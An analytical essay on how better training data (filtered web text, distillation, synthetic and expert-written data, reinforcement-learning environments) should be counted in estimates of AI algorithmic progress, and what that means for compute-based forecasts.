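AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. Distillation was equivalent to increasing pretraining compute by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only severalfold on GPQA. The smallest student model kept most of its teacher's score on MATH but less than half on GPQA and AIME. For a broad range of skills, the essay's rough guess is a severalfold reduction in pretraining compute, probably less than tenfold.

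The students learned from about 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Generating those tokens would have taken DeepSeek-R1 about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP (2 × 37 billion × 4 billion), not counting discarded attempts. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over 13,000 times as much. Counting the compute used to generate the examples as part of a student's training compute would therefore hardly change the estimated gain, which depends almost entirely on how much of the teacher's training compute is also counted.

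### Leaving distilled models out

In their 2025 benchmark-based estimate, Ho and colleagues avoid this choice by dropping distilled models from the data. They want to know how capability depends on the compute of the final training run, and learning from a teacher model obscures that relationship. They find that compute requirements fall by 6× a year without distilled models and by about 5× with them.

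Adding distilled models lowers the rate, but by far less than the uncertainty in either figure. It also brings in another model family, Qwen 2.5, which changes the estimate of how much capability a model gains from compute. The main analysis follows the most capable models of their time, whereas distilled models are often cheaper, weaker versions of those, so the similar results don't show that distillation has little effect on the efficiency of smaller models.

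A more basic problem, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge, is that laboratories often don't disclose whether they distilled a model. Even OpenAI's o3, one of the most capable models of its time, may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Both versions of the analysis could include distilled models that nobody has identified. If hidden distillation became more common over time, newer models would appear to need less compute partly because older models had supplied some of their training, and the estimated rate of progress would be too high.

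Training on a rival's outputs is even harder to detect, because the developer may have no right to them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens this way, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. That is 25 times the amount used to distil DeepSeek-R1. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, reports that an April 2026 White House memorandum described deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns of this kind, mainly from China.

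Some analysts look for signs of distillation by comparing which words and phrases each model uses unusually often and building a family tree from the similarities. One such tree suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. But similar phrasing doesn't show how many tokens of another model's output a developer trained on or how much capability they added, so analysts can't use it to correct a compute estimate.

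Aaron Scher, in his analysis for MIRI, calls the exclusion unprincipled for measuring how fast developers catch up, since they will normally use existing models to train new ones unless they can't get access. Anthropic, for instance, reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. I think Scher is right about catching up. A company that wants to match last year's best model can use last year's teacher model without paying for its training, so its saving is real. But someone estimating how far a leading laboratory can get with its next training run should leave that saving out.

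Analysts also have no agreed rule for counting compute. Epoch AI counts the compute used for pretraining and post-training, but not for generating synthetic data. The EU's AI Act includes compute used to generate synthetic data, while the Biden administration's executive order on AI, since revoked, did not. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that no standard method settles which activities developers should count. Two analysts could therefore attribute different amounts of training compute, and so different gains, to the same model.

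### Text written by models

Synthetic data can be a web page that a model has rewritten, a textbook chapter on a topic the developer chose, or a step-by-step solution to an existing mathematics problem. The student model trains on this text as it would on any other, so the developer can change the corpus without changing the training program.

Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known early case. In 2023, the company trained the first one, a small model for writing code, on filtered code and on textbook-like lessons and exercises generated by GPT-3.5. Microsoft expected a model to learn more from clear explanations than from typical web code, which often depends on other files and explains nothing. The Phi models became a standard example of small models doing unusually well for their training compute. Their results don't separate the effect of the textbook style from the effect of knowledge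 passed on by a stronger model.

Microsoft used GPT-4o to write training text for a later model, phi-4. Epoch AI puts the compute for generating this text at about 25% of phi-4's pretraining compute, and considers that an extreme case. Including it would reduce a gain of 10× to 8×. This correction is modest, but it leaves out all the compute used to train GPT-4o.

Generation can take a much larger share when the student is small. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters writes 100 billion tokens, and a student with 7 billion parameters trains on them once. Generation takes 2 × 70 billion × 100 billion, or 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, and training takes 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Suppose also that the student would have needed five times as many tokens of web text to reach the same score.

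| Compute charged to the student (invented figures) | FLOP | Gain over web text |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 5× |
| Its training and all the writing | 1.8 × 10²² | 1.2× |
| Its training and a tenth of the writing | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 3.8× |

If the model rewrites web pages instead of starting from a short prompt, it also has to process the originals. When the pages are about as long as the new text, this roughly doubles the compute for generation and turns the gain in the second row into a loss. However, a student ten times larger would need ten times as much compute for its own training, while generating the text would take the same amount as before. Synthetic text is therefore more worthwhile when the student is large or the corpus can be reused.

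Most of the controlled evidence comes from small models. In *It's All Training*, the model-written corpus beat the human-written ones at equal student compute. Showing an advantage at equal total compute, including the compute used to write the corpus, would require a different experiment.

The best evidence on total compute is still the 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues, but its student models learned from the teacher's probabilities on ordinary web text, so the result may not carry over to a corpus that the teacher wrote. Such a corpus can cover topics or explanations that are rare on the web, and the developer can check answers and throw out the wrong ones.

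### Answers from paid experts

Laboratories also pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists to write questions, example answers and explanations. This work uses hardly any compute, so even an analyst who counted all of a laboratory's compute would miss it.

Public figures on spending are rough. In early 2026, Ho wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions on data, including environments for reinforcement learning. Surge AI, which sells data from human experts, had reported revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, and he thought its competitor Scale AI was probably in a similar position.

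Anthropic can't have spent more than about $5.3 billion on data as an operating expense in 2025, and it probably spent much less. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports operating expenses of $12.65 billion for that year, of which $7.33 billion went on compute and infrastructure. The remaining $5.3 billion or so covered everything else, including salaries, marketing and purchased data.

Compute spending has since grown, reaching $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The article estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use. Neither article gives a separate figure for data. Purchased data is probably a much smaller expense than compute, but the industry spends billions of dollars on it, so an estimate of efficiency shouldn't treat it as free.

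Money spent on expert-written data looks more like an input than a discovery. Once a researcher has found a better optimizer, a laboratory can use it in every later model without paying for it again. A set of answers from chemists helps mainly with chemistry, so a laboratory that wants the same improvement in tax law has to hire tax lawyers, and it has to keep paying experts to get new answers.

An estimate that counts only compute can mistake spending on data for efficiency. Suppose a laboratory buys $200 million worth of expert answers and then trains a model with $100 million of compute. Without the answers, the same score would have taken $500 million of compute. The gain is 5× if only compute is counted, but about 1.7× ($500 million divided by $300 million) if the answers are included. The laboratory did save money, but most of the apparent gain in efficiency came from leaving out the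 cost of the answers.

The distinction isn't perfectly clear. A laboratory can reuse its answers, and if four such training runs share the $200 million, the gain in total spending rises to 3.3×. Learning which questions are worth paying for is also a discovery. If a researcher finds a way to get the same improvement from a tenth as many answers, the laboratory has become more efficient by any measure.

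### Environments for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, and a program or another model scores the result. Training then makes successful behaviour more likely. The developer must supply an environment: the task, any tools the model may use and a way of scoring its attempts. For a programming task, the environment could be a folder of code with a bug and a set of tests that a correct repair will pass.

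The improvement can be large for the extra compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on AIME 2024 at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps, using about a fifth as much compute as the pretraining of its base model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute to turn it into o1, which raised the score on a set of difficult GPQA questions from 48% to 77%. (That o1 started from GPT-4o is itself a guess, and o1 also thinks for longer before it answers.)

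Such a gain is hard to attribute to either data or algorithms. The model generates the text it learns from, while the environment supplies the task and the score. Good tasks would be of little use without a training method that can learn from them, and the method needs tasks the model can sometimes solve. Researchers could vary the tasks and the training method separately, as Patel and Han did with pretraining corpora and recipes.

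An environment also differs from a teacher in that the model can improve without anyone else's solution. If the tests can verify a correct repair that no existing model could have written, training can make the model better than the best one available. Environments can therefore help the leading laboratory as well as its followers.

Reinforcement learning environments require both money and compute. Developers pay people to design tasks and write tests, and use compute to run the model's attempts, which may number in the millions. When ordinary tests can't judge an answer, developers may train a separate reward model to score it, and compute totals often leave out the compute this takes. Developers can also replace some of the human work with compute. For Kimi K2, Moonshot used models to generate whole environments, including tools, tasks and grading criteria.

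### What developers discover and what they buy

Whether another developer can copy an improvement depends on how much of it is knowledge. A published filtering method can spread quickly, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that a private collection of expert answers makes training more efficient only for the company that holds it. But once that company sells access to its model, a competitor may be able to recover some of what the experts taught the model by training on its outputs.

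| Type of data | What developers discover | What they buy | Compute an estimate may miss | Can another developer copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text | Which pages help a model most | Usually little, since web crawls are free | Grading pages and running the classifier | Yes, if the developer publishes the filter or the corpus |
| Model-written text | Which topics, prompts and checks give useful text | Access to a capable model | Writing the text and training the model that writes it | The method, easily; the text, only if the developer releases it |
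| A teacher's predictions | Which teacher and training settings suit the student | Access to the teacher, unless it is free or in-house | Training the teacher and running it | Yes, with access to the same teacher |
| Expert-written answers | Which questions and explanations help most | Experts' time | Little | By paying for similar answers, or partly by training on the resulting model's outputs |
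| Environments for reinforcement learning | Which tasks teach useful skills, and how to score them reliably | Designers', programmers' and experts' time | Reward models, and models that build the environments | Yes, if they are public; otherwise by building similar ones |

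## Should better data count as algorithmic progress?

Developers improve training data partly through discoveries, such as a better filter, and partly by buying better data. People who would count better data as algorithmic progress mostly have the discoveries in mind. Others would report data separately because it has its own costs and limits, or would hold the training text fixed so that data can't affect the measurement.

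### Arguments for counting data

The usual definition of algorithmic progress mentions only performance and compute. If a developer reaches last year's score with a third less compute, that counts as progress, whatever the cause. In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives "rotary embeddings or training data filtering" as examples of an innovation. (Rotary embeddings encode each token's position.) This definition suits people who want to know what can be done with a given amount of compute. Ho worries, for example, about how soon novices could afford to train a model that helps them make a biological weapon. A data filter that reduces the compute needed brings that date closer just as much as an optimizer that reduces it by the same amount.

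But the definition is also too broad. A developer who trains on leaked exam answers also reaches the old score with less compute, and few people would call that algorithmic progress. Researchers can also use compute-equivalent gains without counting data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses them to compare "training algorithms", and it lists architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and the division of compute between parameters and tokens as parts of an algorithm, but not the choice of text.

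One reader of Beren Millidge's essay agreed with his claim that most algorithmic progress is data progress, but replied, "Yep. Still counts though." The reader described AI companies as a pipeline that finds valuable skills their models lack, builds training data for those skills and adds it to the next large run. Such a pipeline might automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if models never learn as efficiently as people. This is a good argument that gains from data matter, but it doesn't show that they should be counted in the same figure as gains from algorithms. The reader also wanted to know what it would cost to apply this pipeline to every major job as thoroughly as it is now applied to mathematics and coding, and that cost can't be estimated from a single figure for all progress.

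Another argument for counting better data is that a filter is itself an algorithm. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* joked that FineWeb-Edu "was algorithmically filtered, it obviously wasn't manually curated". Researchers also develop filters much as they develop architectures, by training small models with and without a change and keeping what works. Patel and Han report a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in corpora look like something automated researchers could find by running such tests.

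However, the program that prepares the text is separate from the program that learns from it. If a thousand teachers had picked the same pages by hand, without an algorithm, the corpus would save exactly as much training compute. The filter's developers and the teachers would both know which pages help a model learn. The argument is therefore a better case for counting discoveries than for counting programs.

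Another commenter on Byrnes's essay extended the argument to synthetic data, citing AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its training games were data, but the learning algorithm produced them, so nobody would credit its success to a better collection of games. The argument is convincing for self-play but less so for a textbook written by a larger model, where much of the benefit comes from compute already used on that model.

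Improvements in data can also spread between developers, as people expect algorithms to. A rival can copy a published data filter as easily as a published optimizer. In *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, Idahl argues that open projects should devote at least 80% of their development compute to data, because work on data stays useful across generations of models, while newer models often replace an individual model within months. Rivals can't copy a private collection of expert answers, but companies keep some of their algorithms secret too. Whether others can copy an improvement matters, but it doesn't distinguish data from algorithms.

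The last argument for counting better data is that some gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, can't be divided between data and algorithms. The commenter who brought up AlphaGo Zero pointed out that the training tasks would have been useless before the method was invented, and Millidge himself calls the method "vitally dependent" on its datasets. If neither the tasks nor the method saves any compute alone, but together they give a compute-equivalent gain of 8×, then whichever is added last gets credit for the whole gain. Taking the geometric mean over the two orders credits each with √8, or about 2.8×, but that is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't measure what either could do alone.

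Gains from data and algorithms don't always depend on each other. Patel and Han consider pretraining gains from corpora and recipes mostly independent, although in their results the gain from combining them is much smaller than the product of the separate gains. Even gains that do depend on each other can be recorded separately, just as economists record labour and capital separately although a factory needs both workers and machines.

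### Arguments for a separate term

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into growth in compute and a remainder that they call algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge proposed in August 2025 that they use three terms: compute, algorithms and data. He thinks the two-term version leads people to credit recent progress to a stream of clever inventions, when developers were mostly improving their training text.

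A company can reuse a better optimizer for free, but it may have to pay experts again for data on each new subject. Millidge finds it plausible that laboratories' spending on data labelling is growing as fast as their spending on compute, perhaps three- to fourfold a year, though from a much lower base. He says he doesn't have enough data to confirm this.

Data may also run into different limits than algorithms. Patel and Han describe curation as using up a finite stock, and most of the corpora they compared are selections from Common Crawl. Once a developer has found the most useful pages, a better filter can't find many more. Research on algorithms may run out of good ideas too, but nobody knows how many are left.

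Byrnes's essay suggests that this reasoning would require more than three terms. Optimizing training for particular chips also has a limit, since a program can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. If different limits are a reason to separate data from algorithms, they are also a reason to separate this kind of optimization from the invention of new architectures.

Erdil and Besiroglu, whose summary Epoch AI published, had already divided progress in image classification among algorithms, compute and data in 2022. But their data term covered only the number of images. Millidge's also has to cover quality, which has no natural unit, so in practice researchers would have to measure it by how much compute it saves, as they do for algorithms.

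Even a separate data term would combine different things. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes quantity, quality and coverage. Adding more articles of the kind a developer already has increases quantity. Filtering out bad pages raises average quality. If the corpus contains only finished spreadsheets, adding recordings of someone building a financial model in a spreadsheet increases coverage. A developer could run short of one while the others were still improving.

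### Has the model become a better learner?

Millidge also compares the progress of language models to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. Psychologists generally attribute the rise to environmental changes, such as more schooling, because genes can't change that fast. In Millidge's analogy, an older model is like a child who wanders in from the jungle to sit an exam, and a newer one is like a child with the same aptitude who does far better because their parents have drilled them for it since birth. He expects that Llama 2 would still outperform Qwen3 on subjects nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008 and the history of internet spam.

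If the two models' designs are as similar as he claims, training both from scratch on the same text would give nearly the same result. The learning algorithm would have hardly improved, even though the finished models differ greatly. It would therefore be a mistake to take "algorithmic progress" here to mean a machine that learns faster.

But better text can also make a finished model learn faster. The models that Marosi and Antal tested needed very little practice to pick up a withheld skill because of what they had already learned, not because of a new training program. Millidge's argument therefore applies more to the learning algorithm than to the trained model, which is all that users deal with. Users also want the skills that developers aim for, as Millidge accepts.

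In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two effects of data curation. They call it "advancement" when curation raises the best performance a model could reach with unlimited data, and "acceleration" when it lets the model reach the same performance with less data. They developed the theory for a perceptron and tested it on language models. Curation could produce advancement only if the uncurated text differed from the text or tasks used to judge the model in a way that curation could correct. Otherwise, it could only speed up learning, and its advantage over uncurated data tended to shrink as training continued.

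This partly supports Millidge, since the lasting gains come from fitting the corpus to what people want from the model. But a lead can shrink without the compute-equivalent gain shrinking. Suppose a model's avoidable error is 1/D after training on D units of ordinary text and 1/(2D) after D units of curated text.

| Units of text (invented figures) | Error, ordinary text | Error, curated text | Lead | Compute-equivalent gain |
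|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 2× |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 2× |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 2× |

The lead falls by a factor of ten with each row, but a developer using ordinary text still needs twice as much text. A curated corpus that only accelerates learning can therefore behave like a better optimizer. With advancement, the curated corpus eventually reaches scores that no amount of ordinary text could match, so the compute-equivalent gain grows without limit. A developer who measures that gain at a single budget can't tell whether they have achieved acceleration or advancement.

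### Arguments for holding data fixed

If two models train on the same text, the text can't explain why one does better. The NanoGPT speedrun therefore forbids contestants to change the training text. METR values such competitions partly because AI agents can enter under conditions comparable to people's, and by April 2026 the record list credited four recent improvements to agents. If an agent could also replace the training text, nobody could tell from its time whether it had found a better training method or text closer to the test.

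*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* holds data fixed in its experiments, but it lists innovations in data selection among the important contributors to efficiency that its set-up can't measure cleanly. Its totals exclude its literature estimate for data (at most 3×) and an estimate for tokenizers (1.68×) because both are highly uncertain. The paper is therefore weak support for the view that data should never count.

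The usual objection is that frontier developers never hold data fixed. They publish too little to confirm that this is always true, but what they do publish is consistent with it. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a project whose developers kept refining their infrastructure and training settings while working on the data. During the main pretraining run, they added new question-and-answer text and changed the shares of web pages, code, mathematics, books and papers. A rate of progress measured on fixed text would reflect only part of the work in such a project.

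That is a good reason not to use a fixed-data figure to estimate total progress, but it isn't an objection to the measurement itself. A drug trial also holds other treatments constant, even though patients outside it may take several at once. A more serious problem is that the result can depend on which fixed text the researchers use, so a number from one corpus isn't a general measure of how good an optimizer is.

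### Ho's new term and Byrnes's five categories

In February 2026, Ho wrote that "algorithmic progress", a term he had used in the title of his 2024 paper, is "probably a bit of a misnomer", and switched to "software progress". By software he means both algorithms and data. He explains in a footnote that he wants to allow for the possibility that the improvements come from better data.

Ho uses the new name because the causes of the gains are uncertain. He doesn't argue that data is a kind of algorithm, and he estimates the same quantity as before. The new name is an improvement because it no longer implies that researchers know where the gains came from, but it doesn't help separate them by source. The old name is also still in use. The subtitle of Ho's essay, as listed on an Epoch AI topic page, calls it a guide to "algorithmic progress", in quotation marks. Forethought also puts the old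 term in quotation marks, for the same reason.

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, instead separates the gains. He heavily revised his essay on 9 February 2026 and now sorts them into five categories.

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's view of its size |
|---|---|---|
| The learning algorithm | Architectures, optimizers, tokenizers | Beyond the transformer and the better division of compute, probably less than 10× since 2018 |
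| Ways to handle longer texts | Attention methods that need less memory | Probably very important, but he has no figure |
| Optimizations for particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20× over a careless first version, then a ceiling |
| Data | Expert answers, synthetic text, distillation, filtering | Almost certainly improves the best models, by an unknown amount |
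| Changes that are hard to express as efficiency | Learning from human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | No figure |

Byrnes warns that he isn't an expert and has never trained a language model, so the sizes are rough guesses, but the classification doesn't depend on them. He also told a critic that he didn't mean to suggest that only the learning algorithm counts.

Byrnes's reason for dividing progress this way has little to do with language models. He is interested in an older debate about machine learning, and leaving data out is correct for his question. One side of the debate holds that, given the available data and hardware, people quickly get close to the most efficient way of doing a task. The other side expects that many improvements remain, adding up to orders of magnitude, and that finding them will take thousands of person-years. Both sides take the data as given, so efficiency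 gains from better text aren't evidence for either. Byrnes also expects a future kind of AI that doesn't get its abilities from a training corpus, and he would learn little about that from better corpora.

The exchange about FineWeb-Edu shows how easily people can misread a figure when its scope is unclear. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that "compute multipliers" now improve efficiency by about 4× a year. The commenter thought these obviously included better data, while Byrnes took the wording to exclude it. Byrnes also argued that the eight-month estimate mostly excludes data, because better training text only slightly improves perplexity on a fixed test text. His argument understates the effect of data, since adding sources such as Wikipedia to a corpus can greatly improve perplexity on WikiText, one of the estimate's test texts. But he was right that people put such figures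 into forecasts without knowing what they cover.

### Four test cases

A rule for counting progress should classify particular improvements sensibly. Suppose a developer saves training compute with an educational-quality filter, a better program for extracting text from web pages, a licensed archive of books and newspapers, or a new mix of data sources. The table shows whether each saving would count as algorithmic progress. "Data fixed" can mean that the training tokens stay the same, as in the speedrun, or that everyone starts from the same raw crawl and may process it as they like, so the table has a column for each meaning.

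| Improvement | Count every saving | Separate term for data | Same training tokens | Same raw crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational-quality filter | Yes | No, data | No | Yes |
| Better text extractor | Yes | No, data | No | Yes |
| Licensed archive | Yes | No, data | No | No |
| New mixing ratio | Yes | No, data | No | Yes, for sources within the crawl |

FineWeb-Edu's filter identified useful training pages among those everyone already had. Treating this like buying new data would ignore what its developers contributed. But developers also choose what a filter selects for, and this one favoured school science over everyday knowledge, so it would also be misleading to count the whole gain as a general improvement in efficiency.

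The text extractor is the best case for counting better data as algorithmic progress. Better extraction raised scores in *DataComp-LM*, although removing menus and boilerplate has nothing to do with what the benchmarks test. Patel and Han follow the normal practice of classing extraction as data. But Byrnes puts tokenizers under the learning algorithm, and tokenizers and extractors are both programs that determine which tokens the model receives from a given web page. A three-term account can put everything before the tokenizer under data and everything from the tokenizer on under algorithms, which works but separates two neighbouring steps of the same process.

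Licensed archives are the hardest case for people who want to count every data improvement as algorithmic progress. DeepMind's corpus for Gopher included about 2.7 terabytes of news as well as a large collection of books, and Byrnes suspects that much of this text came from Google's own archives. If a company licenses such a collection and then needs a third less compute, its compute requirement has fallen. But nobody has discovered anything, and a competitor who knows what the company did still has to pay for the text, if the owner will sell it at all. The same archive might have saved as much compute years earlier. "Software progress" isn't an accurate name for this gain either, because an archive isn't software.

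Supporters of counting better data could respond by including only savings that come from new knowledge. This rule would exclude the archive but include the filter and the extractor. A contest on a fixed raw crawl would measure roughly the same thing, and the rule arguably fits the ordinary meaning of "algorithmic progress" better than the others do.

A mixing ratio is a handful of numbers that the developer sets before training. Changing it requires no purchase or new program, and a competitor can copy it from one sentence of a technical report. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives 40% human-written and 60% synthetic text, at least 15% each for mathematics and code, and more than 80% English. The developers trained a 10-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens with their old data recipe and again with the new one. The new recipe did better on every group of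 benchmarks, especially mathematics and code. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio, because the new recipe may also have used different text within each source.

It is hard to justify excluding the ratio while counting how compute is divided between parameters and tokens, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* does. Both are decisions about how to allocate a budget, and researchers find good values for both by experiment.

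Even so, one ratio of data sources can be better than another only for a particular purpose. *Advancement or Acceleration?* compares five methods for choosing the shares of seven sources in SlimPajama, a public corpus, using a test that weights every source equally. Training on equal shares already matches that weighting. It gave an average perplexity of 19.71, while the five methods gave between 19.66 and 20.17, with errors of about 0.15. All but the worst of these results are practically the same.

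The averages conceal large differences between sources. The method that did worst overall, DoGE, lowered perplexity on books from 39.6 to 35.5, but raised it on Wikipedia from 20.0 to 23.9 and on code from 5.2 to 6.7. An analyst who tested only on books would have recorded this as progress. DoGE might be progress for a developer building a model for novelists, but it wouldn't reduce the compute needed for a model with broad uses.

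### Which part of the dispute is about words?

Suppose a laboratory makes all four improvements in one year and also adopts a better optimizer. The compute-equivalent gains are 2× for the optimizer, 1.5× for the filter, 1.2× for the extractor, 1.25× for the archive and 1.1× for the ratio. If they multiply without overlap, the total is about 5×.

| Rule (invented figures) | Reported algorithmic progress | What happens to the rest |
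|---|---|---|
| Count every saving | 5.0× | Nothing is left over |
| Separate term for data | 2.0× | 2.5× appears under data |
| Same training tokens | 2.0× | The measurement excludes it |
| Same raw crawl | 4.0× | The measurement excludes the archive |

People can agree that the laboratory now needs a fifth as much compute, and agree on how much each change contributed, but still disagree about whether algorithmic progress was 5× or 2×. That disagreement is about what to call algorithmic progress, which evidence can't settle. Any of the definitions is fine if whoever publishes the number explains what it covers.

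Using the term "algorithmic progress" without saying whether it includes data can still lead to a wrong number. A forecaster who mistakes the 5× total for the gain from algorithms alone might multiply it by another 2.5× for data and get 12.5×. Someone who mistakes the 2× gain from algorithms for the total would expect the laboratory to need 2.5 times as much compute as it does.

Other parts of the dispute concern facts, and new terminology wouldn't resolve them. Millidge and the reader who told him that data "still counts" agree that data contributed most of the recent progress, but they expect different things from it. Millidge took the need for so many expert demonstrations and custom-built tasks as a sign that models still lack the core of learning, and he came to expect human-level AI slightly later. The reader gave substantial weight to the possibility that the same effort could automate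 most jobs anyway. To get closer to agreement, they would need to know how much it costs to teach a model each new skill, whether that cost is falling, and how far training on some tasks improves performance on others.

### Choosing a rule for the purpose

To explain past progress, researchers need to report the contribution of data separately, because a combined total doesn't show what caused the gains. A project proposed on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, would train models with one fixed recipe on datasets from each year between 2014 and 2026. It would also combine old and new recipes with old and new data at several scales. When two changes work only together, as with reinforcement learning and its tasks, it is more honest to report a joint figure than to force a split.

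To compare methods, researchers should hold everything else fixed. For two optimizers that means the same text, and for two filters it means the same model, training recipe and starting pool. Repeating the comparison on a second corpus, or with a second recipe, would show whether the result depends on that choice. *Advancement or Acceleration?* also proposes a check that takes little compute and can be run before curating a corpus. The developer trains one model on the uncurated text and compares its loss on that text with its loss on the target, using another model's losses to correct for some text being naturally harder to predict. If the corrected losses clearly differ, curation may bring a lasting improvement. If they are about the same, curation will probably only speed up learning, although the check can miss some mismatches.

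Forecasters need to include data, because better text affects what a future compute budget can achieve. For a forecast a year ahead, a single rate that combines data and algorithms may be good enough. Using that rate over longer periods means assuming that both will keep improving as they have, but Millidge thinks the easy gains from data will slow and that algorithms may contribute more.

Forethought argues that gains from data could become harder to get as training data approaches the level of the best human work. Filters and paid experts can bring data closer to that level, but going beyond it requires models to produce better examples than any person has written, which takes more thought and more compute. Forethought expects this to cause a one-time slowdown in progress, not a halt. A forecaster who uses a separate rate for data can lower it without changing the rate for algorithms.

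The split also matters to people who want to slow AI development. The Manifund proposal points out that some plans for reducing AI risk depend on restricting algorithms research. If better data alone can save a lot of compute, these restrictions would not slow much of the progress unless they also covered the production of training data.

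## What difference does the answer make to forecasts?

Forecasters usually project how much physical compute developers will use, multiply it by a yearly efficiency factor to get effective compute, and estimate how much effective compute a given capability needs. If the factor includes gains from better training text, forecasters are assuming that developers will keep improving the text at the same pace.

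### A four-year projection

The efficiency factor can move a forecast by years. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system comparable to the human brain, and her median date for human-level AI was about 2050. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho cites an argument that her date may have been over a decade too late because she underestimated software progress.

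The training compute of leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard as of November 2026. Four more years at that pace would multiply it by 625. In the grid of recipes and corpora from 2019 to 2025, efficiency improved 1.57× a year from recipes and corpora together, and 1.24× a year from model recipes alone. Over four years these compound to about 6× (1.57⁴) and 2.4× (1.24⁴). Ho's best guess for efficiency gains at the frontier is much higher, at 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

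| Assumption | Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency gain over four years | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only model-side gains continue | 1.24× | 2.4× | 1,500× |
| Data gains stop after two years | 1.57×, then 1.24× | 3.8× | 2,400× |
| Data and model gains both continue | 1.57× | 6.1× | 3,800× |
| Low end of Ho's interval | 2× | 16× | 10,000× |
| Ho's best guess | 10× | 10,000× | 6.3 million× |
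| High end of Ho's interval | 50× | 6.3 million× | 3.9 billion× |

At the small-scale rates, losing all further gains from data would make little difference. Effective compute after four years would be 2.6 times lower, which seven months of growth in physical compute would offset. The loss could be far larger at Ho's rate of 10× a year. If data accounts for half of that rate on a log scale, the remaining gains are about 3.2× a year, or 100× over four years instead of 10,000×. Offsetting that loss would take nearly three years of growth in physical compute.

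The small-scale rates are not estimates of the frontier rate, because the runs behind them used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP and so miss any improvement that helps only at larger scale. They also leave out reinforcement learning, expert-written answers and everything companies keep secret. On the other hand, the gain from strict filtering may shrink in larger runs. Even 1.24× could be too high for a world in which data stops improving, because the gains from recipes and corpora overlap. If the newer recipes help mainly with older text, they might add only about 1.2× over four years.

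Ho's guess includes post-training, which partly explains why it is so much higher. He calls the evidence for it shoddy and says the number might change from one day to the next. Compounded over four years, the two ends of his interval differ by a factor of almost 400,000, so uncertainty about the total rate matters more than the split between data and algorithms.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announces a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and reports a 2.5× improvement in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. Moonshot credits changes to the architecture and "refined training and data recipes", but gives no separate figure for data. The improvement is near the low end of Ho's interval, though one company's figure for one pair of models can't establish the general rate.

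Multiplying the two factors also assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate if compute growth slowed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that progress in METR's time horizons is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve progress. That would require efficiency gains to slow too, for example because researchers need ever larger experiments to find them. Suppose physical compute grew only 2.2× a year, which is half as fast as 5× in logarithms. Effective compute would rise about 3,800× in four years if efficiency kept improving at the paper's estimate of 3.5× a year, but only about 300× if efficiency growth halved in the same way. Data bought from experts might be less sensitive to a compute slowdown, since it depends mainly on money.

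*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate coding and then AI research, states no rate of improvement for data but implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. One of its authors, Eli Lifland, guesses that modelling data would make the forecast dates a bit later, at least if developers can't fully rely on synthetic data. He moved his median date from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, partly for this reason and also to allow for mistakes in the model.

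### How much better text is left?

Filtering the same web crawl again can't bring gains forever, and the scores for successive corpora may already show diminishing returns. On the same nine benchmarks, the average score rose by 2.3 points from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu and by another 1.3 from there to Ultra-FineWeb. Two steps aren't enough to establish a trend, though.

The total amount of text is also limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate counts only text good enough for training and allows for using it more than once. The paper's 80% interval for when developers would be using all of it runs from 2026 to 2032.

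The date when training text runs out depends on how many tokens developers use per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, at the usual 20, there was enough text for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which they expected in 2028. With five times as many, the text would run out by 2027, and with a hundred times as many, by 2025.

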